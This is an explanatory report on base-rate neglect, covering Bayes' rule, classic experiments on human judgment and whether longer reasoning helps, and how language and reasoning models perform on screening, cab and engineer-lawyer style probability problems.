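# Base-rate neglect in reasoning models, and whether remedies from research on human judgment correct it

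## Base rates, case evidence and reasoning models

Base-rate neglect is the error of giving too little weight to how common an outcome is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. A doctor makes this error when they see a positive test for a rare disease and forget that the disease is rare. Psychologists have studied base-rate neglect in people since the early 1970s. Whether language models, the AI systems that produce text, make the same error now matters because people ask them for diagnoses, risk estimates and forecasts.

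Such a judgment involves two kinds of information. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs in a group of cases. For example, 1% of the people in a town might have a disease. A *case-specific cue* is a detail about the individual case, such as a symptom, a personality sketch or a news item. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, specifies how to combine the two.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

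The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what one believed before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds express what one should believe afterwards. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

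Suppose a screening test flags 90% of people who have a disease (its hit rate) and 10% of people who don't (its false-positive rate). A positive result is then nine times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, so its likelihood ratio is 9. The probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease still depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds after a positive test | Probability of disease | The same in counts, per 1,000 people tested |
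|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 11 | 8.3% | 9 of 108 positives are sick |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 90 of 180 positives are sick |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 27 to 7 | 79.4% | 270 of 340 positives are sick |

Someone who ignored the base rate altogether would treat sickness and health as equally likely beforehand and answer 90% every time. That answer is about 11 points too high at a base rate of 30% and about 82 points too high at 1%. Neglect therefore causes a much larger error when the outcome is rare than when it is fairly common.

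A base rate is one source of a prior, but the two terms do not mean the same thing. Suppose a patient from the 1% group tests positive and then takes a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of those of the first. The base rate is still 1%, but the prior for the second test is 8.3%, and another positive result raises the probability to 45%.

### When the case should win

It is still reasonable to rely on the details of a case. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel works through a problem about a hit-and-run accident in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977). In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness says that the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness names either color correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds in favor of Green are 3 to 17 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of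 41%. Although the witness is fairly good, the cab was probably Blue, because there are so many Blue cabs that a report of "Green" comes more often from a Blue cab mistaken for Green (17% of all cabs) than from a Green cab seen correctly (12%).

If the witness is instead right 99.9% of the time, the likelihood ratio becomes 999 and the probability that the cab was Green rises to 99.4%. Anyone who ignored the base rate and trusted the witness would be off by half a percentage point. Bar-Hillel says the base rate should be an important guide unless the evidence about the case is extremely good. How good the evidence must be depends on the base rate. If the same witness reported a kind of cab that makes up one in a million, the report would be right about 0.1% of the time.

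So whether an answer far from the base rate shows neglect depends on how strongly the details of the case support it.

### Detecting neglect without knowing the strength of the evidence

Usually nobody knows the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A court can test a witness's reliability, but there is no agreed likelihood ratio for "he enjoys mathematical puzzles" as evidence that a man is an engineer. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky avoided this problem by giving two groups the same personality sketches. They told one group that 30 of the 100 men described were engineers and the other group that 70 were.

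If the prior odds are *Q*₁ in one group and *Q*₂ in the other, and the sketch has an unknown likelihood ratio *R*, the correct posterior odds are *Q*₁ × *R* and *Q*₂ × *R*. *R* cancels when one is divided by the other, so the odds in the second group should be *Q*₂/*Q*₁ times the odds in the first, whatever the sketch contains. Raising the base rate from 30% to 70% moves the prior odds from 3/7 to 7/3, so the posterior odds should rise by a factor of 5.44. Raising it from 25% to 75% should multiply them by 9. If people's answers barely differ between the groups, they are neglecting the base rate, and the experimenter can show this without estimating *R*.

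The test must change only the base rate and keep the sketch the same. The reader must also have reason to believe that the sketch was drawn at random from the stated group.

With more than two base rates, researchers usually turn the comparison into a slope. Taking logarithms changes the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so that a plot of the log of the judged odds against the log of the base-rate odds should be a straight line with a slope of 1. The strength of the evidence only moves the line up or down. The economist David Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, introduced a regression of this kind, and Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, call his model the most popular one for empirical work on how people revise beliefs. In its simplest form it reads:

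log(judged odds) = *c* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(prior odds)

Here *d* is the weight on the prior and *c* is the weight on the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, both equal 1. The table below shows the effect of different values of *d* when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and *c* = 1.

| Slope (*d*) | Answer at a 25% base rate | Answer at a 75% base rate | Factor by which the odds rise |
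|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete neglect) | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| 0.5 (partial neglect) | 63% | 84% | 3 |
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| 2 (over-weighting) | 25% | 96% | 81 |

A single answer can't do the same job, because *c* can be wrong as well. Many people under-react to new evidence, which economists and psychologists call conservatism. Chan and colleagues point out that conservatism moves beliefs too little and base-rate neglect moves them too far, so the net error depends on which is stronger. The two can cancel, as when someone who puts half the proper weight on both the prior and the evidence takes the screening test problem at a 10% base rate and answers exactly 50%, which is correct. At a 1% base rate, the same person answers 23%, when the correct answer is 8.3%.

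The slope also has a weakness, because some people dislike extreme numbers and shade every answer toward 50%, which flattens the line even if they weighed the base rate properly. Comparing problems that have the same correct answer can separate this habit from base-rate neglect. For example, a base rate of 25% with a likelihood ratio of 9 and a base rate of 50% with a likelihood ratio of 3 both lead to 75%. Someone who only shades answers will report the same number for both problems, while someone who ignores base rates will report 90% for the first and 75% for the second.

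### Too little weight, too much weight, and the wrong number

In the strict sense, base-rate neglect is a slope below 1 and over-weighting is a slope above 1. Over-weighting is easy to confuse with dismissing the case evidence. Suppose a person hears of a positive screening result at a base rate of 10% and answers 10%. They may have dismissed the test, or they may have taken it at face value but given the base rate twice its proper weight. Raising the base rate to 30% separates the two explanations, because someone who dismisses the test will now answer 30%, while someone who doubles the weight on the base rate will answer 62%. The correct answer at that base rate is 79.4%.

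Using a wrong base rate is different from neglecting one, since a reasoner can weigh a wrong number correctly. Sometimes the wrong number comes from memory or a guess. Kahneman and Tversky asked 69 people to estimate what share of American graduate students were in each of nine fields. On average they put humanities and education at 20% and computer science at 7%, or odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of humanities and education. Kahneman and Tversky remark that the true odds were considerably higher. Someone who applied Bayes' rule correctly to that estimate would therefore still have overestimated the probability that a student was in computer science.

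Sometimes a base rate is accurate but comes from the wrong group. Suppose a patient tests positive at a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, but the doctor uses the 1% rate for the whole town. The doctor does the arithmetic correctly and gets an 8.3% chance that the patient has the disease, when the correct figure is 79.4%. The group of past cases used to calculate a base rate is called the *reference class*, and for unusual events it can be hard to say which class is suitable.

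Telling a reasoner to pay more attention to the base rate should help one who neglects it. It will make matters worse for one who already gives it too much weight, and a reasoner with the wrong base rate will rely on it even more. When a posed problem states the base rate, a mistake comes from how the reasoner uses it. In a forecast of a real event, the reasoner usually has to find the base rate too, so a bad forecast could come from finding the wrong one or from using it badly.

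### Reasoning models and reasoning budgets

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, made up of *reasoning tokens*, before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, tells developers that these tokens help a model plan, inspect alternatives and recover from ambiguity. According to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, users of the company's programming interface cannot see these tokens but pay for them. Outside researchers can therefore often measure how long a model reasoned without being able to read its reasoning.

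Longer chains can be expected to help with base rates because the screening problem takes several steps. The model has to convert the base rate to odds, work out the likelihood ratio, multiply the two, and convert the result back to a probability. With room to write, it can write down each result and use it in the next step, which it can't do if it answers at once. It can also go back and notice that it left out the base rate.

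Longer reasoning could also make answers worse. A case description contains many details while the base rate is one number, so a long chain of reasoning has many chances to dwell on the details. Suppose the base rate of an outcome is 10% and the description as a whole is evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The correct answer is 14%. But suppose the chain goes through five details that all restate the same underlying trait, and treats each as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is then 7.6, and the answer rises to 46%. Each step looks reasonable and the base rate gets its full weight, but the answer is far too high because the chain has counted one piece of evidence five times. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do this.

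The obvious experiment is to vary the *reasoning budget*, the limit or effort level that a user requests for the chain, but the model may use less reasoning than the budget allows. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, defines the budget as the maximum number of reasoning tokens and notes that Claude may leave part of it unused, especially above 32,000. According to the documentation for Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the effort level as a ceiling and may produce no reasoning tokens on easy prompts, even at higher levels. A short textbook problem about cabs could well be such a prompt. If an experimenter found no difference between "low" and "high" effort on it, the model might have produced no reasoning tokens at either level.

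Some newer models allow even less control. According to *Adaptive thinking*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service AWS, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects both a fixed token budget and a request to switch reasoning off, so an experimenter cannot compare it with the same model without reasoning. The user sets an effort level instead. Developers can also make Claude reason more or less often by adding a few sentences to its standing instructions, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. An instruction meant to improve a model's use of base rates may therefore also change how long it reasons, and careful researchers have to count the tokens used before they credit an improvement to the instruction itself or to the change in reasoning length.

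### Stability and accuracy

Longer reasoning, or a better instruction, might also make a model's answers steadier without making them better. *Stability* is how little a judgment changes across repeated runs, different wordings and irrelevant details. Accuracy is how close it comes to the truth. Take the screening problem at a base rate of 1%, where the correct answer is 8.3%, and let two models answer it five times each:

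- Model A: 90%, 91%, 90%, 90%, 89%
- Model B: 3%, 14%, 6%, 12%, 7%

Model A's answers barely vary between runs, but each is off by about 82 points. Model B's answers vary much more, but none is off by more than 6 points, and their average is almost exactly right. Averaging many runs would remove most of Model B's error but would not reduce Model A's.

Stability and accuracy are easy to tell apart on posed problems, because the correct answer is known. With forecasts, a researcher can measure stability immediately by asking the model again, but can't measure accuracy until the outcomes are known.

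## What experiments on people show, and what longer thought does to their judgment

### The engineer-lawyer experiment

Most research on base-rate neglect in people goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with descriptions of engineers and lawyers. They recruited volunteers through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and told them that psychologists had interviewed 100 engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. They told 85 of the volunteers that the group included 30 engineers, and the other 86 that it included 70. Everyone then read five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

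The answers averaged 50% in the first group and 55% in the second across the five descriptions. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.2 instead of the required 5.44, which would have raised an answer of 50% to about 84%.

These people had understood the numbers. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them about a man drawn at random, without describing him, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. Another of the five descriptions was of Dick, who is 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this sketch to carry no information about Dick's profession, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%. Instead, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

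Kahneman and Tversky attribute base-rate neglect to *representativeness*, their term for judging probability by resemblance. When people are asked how likely it is that Jack is an engineer, they answer the easier question of how much he resembles their picture of an engineer. The number of engineers in the room doesn't affect the resemblance, so people ignore that number.

In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested whether people neglect base rates, using a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather unsociable student with a taste for science fiction. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how much Tom resembled the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The correlation between the two average rankings was 0.97, while judged likelihood correlated at −0.65 with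 the estimated size of the fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in the combined field of humanities and education, which other volunteers had estimated to be about three times as large.

The psychology students did not think the sketch was strong evidence, so its strength cannot justify that ranking. The sketch was said to come from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to ambiguous material. The students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time. In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that students make correct predictions from sketches like these in 55% of cases, and told another group 27%. The group told 27% was less confident in its first choices (56% against 70%), but its rankings followed the base rates no more closely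 than the other group's.

### When people do use base rates

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake in the cab problem, which involves no stereotype. Bar-Hillel reports that the median answer among 147 people in three studies was 80%, the witness's accuracy, when the correct answer was 41%. She then gave about 45 problems of this kind to some 1,500 people. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University who took the problems as part of their entrance exam, so they had good reason to try hard.

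In the 1980 version of this work, Bar-Hillel argues that people neglect base rates because they rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem and let the more relevant piece dominate. Information seems more relevant if it is about the particular case or seems to describe a cause of the outcome. People combine two pieces only when they find them about equally relevant. The share of Blue cabs in a city seems like only a general statistic, whereas the witness saw the actual cab, so people rely on the witness.

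If this is right, making a base rate look like a cause should lead people to use it. Bar-Hillel kept the numbers of the cab problem and changed the story. A pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right 80% of the time points to the second motor. The base rate now describes how prone each motor is to break down. The median answer from 39 people was 40%, almost exactly right. In another version, she made the evidence about the particular case look more like a statistic. Instead of seeing a Green cab, the victim heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The median answer from 35 people was 48%.

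The effect was inconsistent, though. Across five stories built like the motor problem, the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%, and in three of the five the most common answer was still 80%. In the motor problem itself, answers were widely scattered, mostly between 15% and 80%, as if people were roughly averaging the two numbers, so a median near 41% doesn't mean they were doing Bayesian arithmetic.

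Someone who hastily swapped the question for one about resemblance might notice after thinking longer, but someone who considered the base rate and judged it irrelevant might just reach the same judgment again. An experiment described by Bar-Hillel favors the second possibility. Lyon and Slovic gave people written arguments that only the base rate matters, that only the witness matters, and, correctly, that both do. Half chose the argument for the witness alone.

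### Under-use or complete neglect?

The 1973 result was close to complete neglect, but a much larger recent test found milder neglect. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the problem to 2,058 Americans as part of a long survey they built to test computer simulations of individual people. Each person read only the description of Jack. About four weeks later the same people answered again with the same base rate.

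| Experiment | Mean answer, 30 engineers | Mean answer, 70 engineers | Factor by which the odds rise | Implied weight on the base rate (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, five sketches | 50% | 55% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first round | 52.2% | 68.0% | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| Toubia and colleagues, second round | 52.4% | 70.7% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| Bayes' rule | | | 5.44 | 1 |

The last two columns are rough because they come from averaged answers, but they still show that people adjusted too little for the base rate. Their answers moved by 16 to 18 points when it changed. If 52% was right for the group that heard about 30 engineers, the other group should have answered about 86%, which is 34 points higher.

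Toubia and colleagues list this as the only one of their 11 experiments comparing separate groups in which the classic result did not reappear. That is fair if the classic result is "no difference", as they describe it. But Kahneman and Tversky had found a small, statistically significant difference, so both studies found neglect, but in different amounts. It is not clear why the amounts differ, though the cover story is one possible reason. The 1973 instructions mentioned a panel of experts who were "highly accurate" at this task and promised a bonus for coming close to their estimates, which may have suggested that the sketches were very informative. The 2025 version left this out. The 1973 volunteers also read five sketches in a row while the base rate stayed the same, which could have drawn their attention to the sketches.

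The milder result is consistent with Jonathan Koehler's review of the literature, *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996). Koehler concluded that psychologists had overstated the fallacy and that people almost always use base rates to some degree. People give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience, when the problem lets them think in counts, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the case evidence.

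An average, however, can't show whether everyone uses the base rate a little or some people use it fully and others not at all. Suppose that everyone reads Jack's description as evidence for "engineer" with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who ignores the base rate will answer 60% in either group, while someone who follows Bayes' rule will answer 39% in one group and 78% in the other. If 60% of people ignored the base rate and 40% followed Bayes' rule, the mean answers would be 52% and 67%, very close to the survey's results, even though no individual would be under-using the base rate by half.

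There is good evidence that people do differ in this way. Most earlier studies used only problems with very low base rates and very accurate tests, as Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*. They tested a much wider range of problems and analyzed each participant separately. Neglect still appeared across this range, but participants fell into two clusters, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that almost entirely accounted for it. The first cluster fitted a model in which people add up the pieces of information with fixed weights, while Bayes' rule best described the second. Koehler's "almost always used" therefore seems right for groups but not for many of the individuals in them. A remedy could also raise a group's average either by changing everyone's judgments slightly or by getting a few people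 to account for the base rate fully.

### Whether the laboratory standard is fair

Koehler also objects to the standard itself. He argues that few real tasks fit the form Bayes' rule needs, and that experimenters often call an answer an error without checking whether the rule's assumptions hold or asking what the person was trying to achieve. In some settings the base rate adds nothing to the case evidence, so people can ignore it without judging any less accurately. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), accepted most of this but defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful.

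People may not believe that the sketch was drawn at random. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) argued that the engineer-lawyer problem is about revising probabilities only for someone who takes the random draw seriously. A reader who suspects that the experimenter picked Jack on purpose has no reason to start from 30%. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti, 2023) reviews such studies and reports that neglect shrinks considerably when people watch the draw or make it themselves. It also describes an experiment in which people relied more on a sketch when they thought a psychologist had written it than when they thought a computer had compiled it. People seem to assume, reasonably enough, that someone who gives them information means them to use it.

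Ferreira and colleagues then measured how strong each description was as evidence for each reader. They asked 80 students in Lisbon what percentage of engineers, and what percentage of lawyers, would fit each description, and chose base rates to suit each student's estimates. For example, a student who thought a description fitted 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers might read that the sample held 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. For that student the correct answer is 25%, since odds of 1 to 9 times a likelihood ratio of 3 are odds of 1 to 3. A student with different estimates would see a different sample, but the correct answer would still be 25%.

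The students did fairly well when judged against their own beliefs. When the correct answers were 25%, 50% and 75%, the median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, though individual answers were off by 20 points on average. The mean answer was too high where 25% was correct and too low where 75% was correct. Ferreira and colleagues interpret this as under-weighting of the base rate. That may be right, but people who shade every answer toward 50% would produce the same pattern. The students also had an unusual amount of help, because the problem reminded them of their own two percentages just before they answered, so they had every number the calculation needs.

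### Does it help to think longer?

According to a popular explanation of base-rate neglect, longer thought should reduce it. *Dual-process theories* divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. In the traditional version, the stereotype comes to mind at once, while using the base rate takes effort. People therefore neglect the base rate when they stop at their first thought, but may correct themselves if they keep thinking.

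Obrecht and Chesney (2016), in *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, tested this on 438 students at two American universities. A typical problem described a sample of 997 nurses and 3 doctors, and then Paul, who lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. The students said whether Paul was a doctor or a nurse on a scale from 1 (very confident that he is a doctor) to 6 (very confident that he is a nurse). Some of them first rated the strength of a statement that pointed to the 997 nurses, which raised the average answer from 2.57 to 2.91. Rating a statement that pointed to Paul's doctor-like traits also moved answers toward "nurse", from 2.61 to 2.86. If the statements had worked only by drawing attention to one side, the second kind should have moved answers toward "doctor". Obrecht and Chesney conclude that the statements increased base-rate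 use by getting people to think at all.

The gain was real but small. The middle of the scale is 3.5, so even the students who rated a statement about the nurses still leaned toward "doctor" on average. For that answer to be right, Paul's description would have to be more than 332 times as probable for a doctor as for a nurse. Most of the benefit went to students who scored low on a numeracy test. Low scorers averaged 2.15 with no statement to rate and 2.85 when they rated the statement about the base rate. High scorers averaged about the same in both conditions, at 2.76 and 2.68. Explaining in the statement why the base rate was relevant made no measurable difference to the answers. Obrecht and Chesney acknowledge that they assumed, without checking, that rating a statement makes people deliberate.

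Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that using base rates requires slow thought. In *Base Rates*, Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014) told people to answer similar problems either by their beliefs about the person or by the statistics. When the two kinds of information disagreed, people slowed down and lost confidence whichever one they were supposed to use, and the interference was equal in both directions. If the stereotype came to mind quickly and the base rate slowly, the stereotype should have interfered with answers based on the statistics, but the base rate should have come too late to interfere with answers based on beliefs. One of the three experiments imposed a time limit. The problems described samples with 995 people in one group and 5 in the other, an imbalance much harder to overlook than 70 and 30.

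In *Fast Logic?*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) asked people to answer each problem twice. People had to give the first answer under time pressure while holding something else in memory, but could take as long as they liked over the second. Most of those whose second answer was right had also been right the first time. If Bago and De Neys are right, longer thought mostly confirms first answers and only occasionally corrects them. *The temporal dynamics of base rate neglect*, by Travers, Rolison and Feeney, questions whether people have good statistical intuitions.

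A recent model shows how extra thought could make judgments worse. *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning* (Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 151 people gave rapid answers to 240 short problems. The researchers independently varied the base rate and the strength of the stereotype, which they measured with the help of language models. Of the participants, 54% relied mainly on stereotypes, 17% relied mainly on base rates, and 28% used both more evenly.

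They then fitted a *drift diffusion model*, a standard model of quick choices in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, each tied to an answer. The direction of the drift depends on how much weight the person puts on the stereotype and on the base rate. Thinking longer corresponds to setting the thresholds further apart. This gives the noise more time to cancel out, so the answer follows the drift more reliably, but it doesn't change the drift's direction. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the distance to the thresholds squares the odds of a correct answer. Someone who is right 70% of the time improves to 84%, and someone who is right 30% of the time falls to 16%. Beucler and colleagues conclude more cautiously that more deliberation does not necessarily make strongly biased people more accurate. Their results are preliminary, and they did not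 vary how long people thought, so this conclusion is a prediction of the model.

Ferreira and colleagues also gave the Lisbon students a test of *cognitive reflection*, made up of questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The more reflective students made smaller errors on the base-rate problems, but their errors tended to go in the same direction. The less reflective students made larger, more random errors, which partly cancelled out over several problems. The more reflective students were therefore more accurate on each problem, but possibly less accurate when errors are averaged over many. This is only a hint about the effect of longer thought, because the study compared kinds of people and did not test thinking time.

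### When more thought means more details

People who think longer about a case often go over more of its details. Whether this helps their judgment depends on how they treat details that carry little or no information.

*The Dilution Effect* (Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley, 1981) found that useless details weaken the influence of useful ones. In one experiment, social work students judged how likely various men were to be child abusers. A fact that readers considered a warning sign raised the students' estimates. When the researchers added details that readers considered uninformative, the estimates became less extreme, though under Bayes' rule such details should not have changed them.

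One likely reason is that people average pieces of evidence when they should multiply them. Bar-Hillel's version of the cab problem with two witnesses is an example. One witness is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and both say the cab was Green. The second witness raises the correct probability of Green from 41% to 62%. But 24 of 29 people answered 75%, which is midway between the two witnesses' accuracies and lower than the 80% people typically give when there is only one witness.

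If irrelevant details can dilute useful evidence about a case, they can presumably dilute a base rate too, which may be what happened with Dick. When an outcome is rare, moving an estimate toward 50% can make it much too high. Bar-Hillel also cites a 1955 study in which people predicted how strangers from a familiar population would fill in a questionnaire. Their predictions got worse after they had a chance to watch the strangers. She suggests that people used what they saw in place of what they already knew about the population, although the study did not test this explanation.

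Dilution isn't always harmful. People's predictions from a striking detail are often too extreme, so adding irrelevant information could bring them closer to the truth by accident.

Making people try harder can strengthen the effect. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had students predict another student's grades from facts such as how many hours he studied each week, with or without irrelevant facts about him. Students who expected to have to justify their predictions afterwards used more of the information but were no better at telling which of it was useful, and the irrelevant facts diluted their predictions more. This is probably the closest human experiment to asking a reasoning model to write out its reasons at length. The resemblance is loose, though, because people who expect to justify themselves also worry about what the listener will think.

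Searching for reasons can also change what people prefer. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams, but 0.11 for those who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people write down the reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. The sample was small, and preferences for jam, unlike probability estimates, have no correct answer. Later research claimed that people choose better between complicated options when distracted than when they deliberate, but this did not hold up when Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested it on a large sample. These findings therefore don't justify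 concluding that people should generally think less.

The order in which details arrive may matter too. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people revised a probability as evidence came in step by step. On average they gave too little weight to their previous belief at each step, although individuals differed widely. Those who gave it the least weight were also the most swayed by the latest evidence. A person who begins a long deliberation with the base rate could therefore give it less and less weight, even without deciding it was irrelevant.

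### What to expect from longer reasoning

These experiments suggest that longer thought helps when it leads someone to do a calculation, and that it can do harm when it only turns up more details. The evidence that it helps is better. The Lisbon students had all the numbers they needed, and their median answers were close to correct. A prompt to think gave the most help to people who were least likely to use the numbers unprompted. The evidence that it can do harm is more indirect, because the dilution experiments varied how many details people saw and not how long they thought.

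For reasoning models, this means that longer reasoning should help most with problems like the cab problem, which state every number the calculation needs. With a personality sketch or a patient's file, a model that reasons longer could count the same evidence several times or average in uninformative details. If the outcome is rare and the details seem to point toward it, either mistake makes the estimate too high.

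## How language models do on base-rate problems

How well a language model handles a base-rate problem depends on how much of the information needed for the calculation the problem gives. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) tested models on problems that stated both the base rate and the strength of the evidence, only the base rate, or neither. The models were tested in the summer of 2024, and none was a reasoning model in the present sense. Newer work has superseded the results for problems that state both, but the experiments still seem to be the most direct evidence on the other two kinds.

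### When the problem states every number

Li and Rui rewrote the cab problem as an assault case. In their version, 85% of people in a city are shorter than 185 cm, and a witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says that the attacker was 185 cm or taller. The numbers match the cab problem's, so the correct answer is again 41%. Li and Rui put the question to each model at least 100 times and counted answers from 40% to 43% as correct. The five strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were right 96% of the time on average. Four cheaper models averaged 67%, and the small or outdated ones averaged 11%. The weaker models often miscalculated or misunderstood the question, so their low scores don't necessarily show base-rate neglect.

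In another version, 85% of *attackers* are shorter than 185 cm. Bar-Hillel found that people often use a base rate more when it looks like a cause. But the models did worse on this version, and the five strongest were right only 75% of the time. This may be because the problem also mentions that short and tall people are equally common in the population. A model that took 50% as its base rate would answer 80%, which would be using the wrong base rate rather than neglecting one. Li and Rui report only how often the answers were right, so we can't tell from their data whether models made this error.

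The strongest models scored 39% on a version where a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, contradicts the first. The low score is probably due to an error in Li and Rui's answer key, which gives 41%, the correct probability given the first witness alone. The second witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, which lowers the correct probability to 23% if the two witnesses err independently. The models may therefore have ignored the second witness in 39% of their answers.

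By late 2026, leading models were making almost no errors on fully stated problems. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 24 new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. Half used a test with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, like the screening example at the start of this report, and half used 80% and 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were off by less than 0.003 percentage points on average, little more than rounding error. Their slopes, which measure the weight on the base rate, were 1.000. Even Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model run with reasoning switched off, was off by only 0.02 points.

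Jhang planned formal tests of base-rate neglect on these problems but dropped them after a trial run in which every direct answer was within one point of the correct one. The problems also can't show whether a remedy works, because there is almost no error to correct.

### The same numbers in a story

Jhang's main problems present the numbers clearly. When Jhang put the numbers into short stories in follow-up experiments, some models made large errors. These experiments did not include GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four of the five models in the main follow-up ran without reasoning, and their average errors were mostly between 10 and 30 points. The fifth, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, made almost no errors even at low effort. This fits the idea that a model will do the calculation if it can write out the steps, but the evidence is only suggestive because the models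 differ in many other ways.

The follow-ups also tested whether the form of the requested answer matters. Models had to give a single estimate, five weighted estimates that the researcher then averaged, or a single estimate first and then five. In a fourth version, they wrote the prior, the shift due to the evidence and the final estimate on separate lines.

A pilot with only four problems per format made some of these look promising. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, was off by 10.9 points with a single estimate and 19.3 points with five free estimates. Committing to a point estimate first cut the error to 7.3 points, and the scaffold cut it to 6.4. The next experiment used eight problems and gave a different picture:

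| Model | Single estimate | Five estimates | Point estimate first, then five | Prior-then-evidence scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning on) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.7 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 25.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

The numbers are average errors in percentage points. The scaffold had nearly halved GPT-4o mini's error in the pilot, but here it raised that error by about 10 points. It clearly helped only NVIDIA's Nemotron. Each format had eight problems, so a few odd answers can change an average a lot. In four-fifths of the trials, the models had to answer on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, so some of the error may come from converting between scales.

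Jhang then ran two larger experiments with analysis plans fixed in advance, each using 12 base-rate problems and four models without reasoning. Committing to a point estimate first changed the average error by 0.2 points, give or take about 1.5, so the pilot's gain did not replicate. Simply asking the models to work through the arithmetic did far better than any of the special formats, cutting the error from 5.1 points to 0.8. Asking for five weighted estimates raised it from 5.1 to 10.5.

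The averages don't show whether base-rate neglect caused the large errors. On the ordinary 0-to-100 scale, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers to the story problems matched one of the three percentages in the story. An answer equal to the hit rate would look like neglect, as when people repeat the witness's 80% in the cab problem, but one equal to the base rate would mean that the model had ignored the evidence. Jhang counts both as the same kind of match.

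### When only the base rate is given

For their second test, Li and Rui adapted the engineer-lawyer experiment. The model reads a description of Jason, who was drawn at random from a group of 100 professors. Either 25 or 75 of them are in computer science, and the rest are in the humanities. In one description, Jason fits the stereotype of a computer scientist. He is careful and conservative, and he enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles. The odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be 9 times as high when the group has 75 computer scientists as when it has 25.

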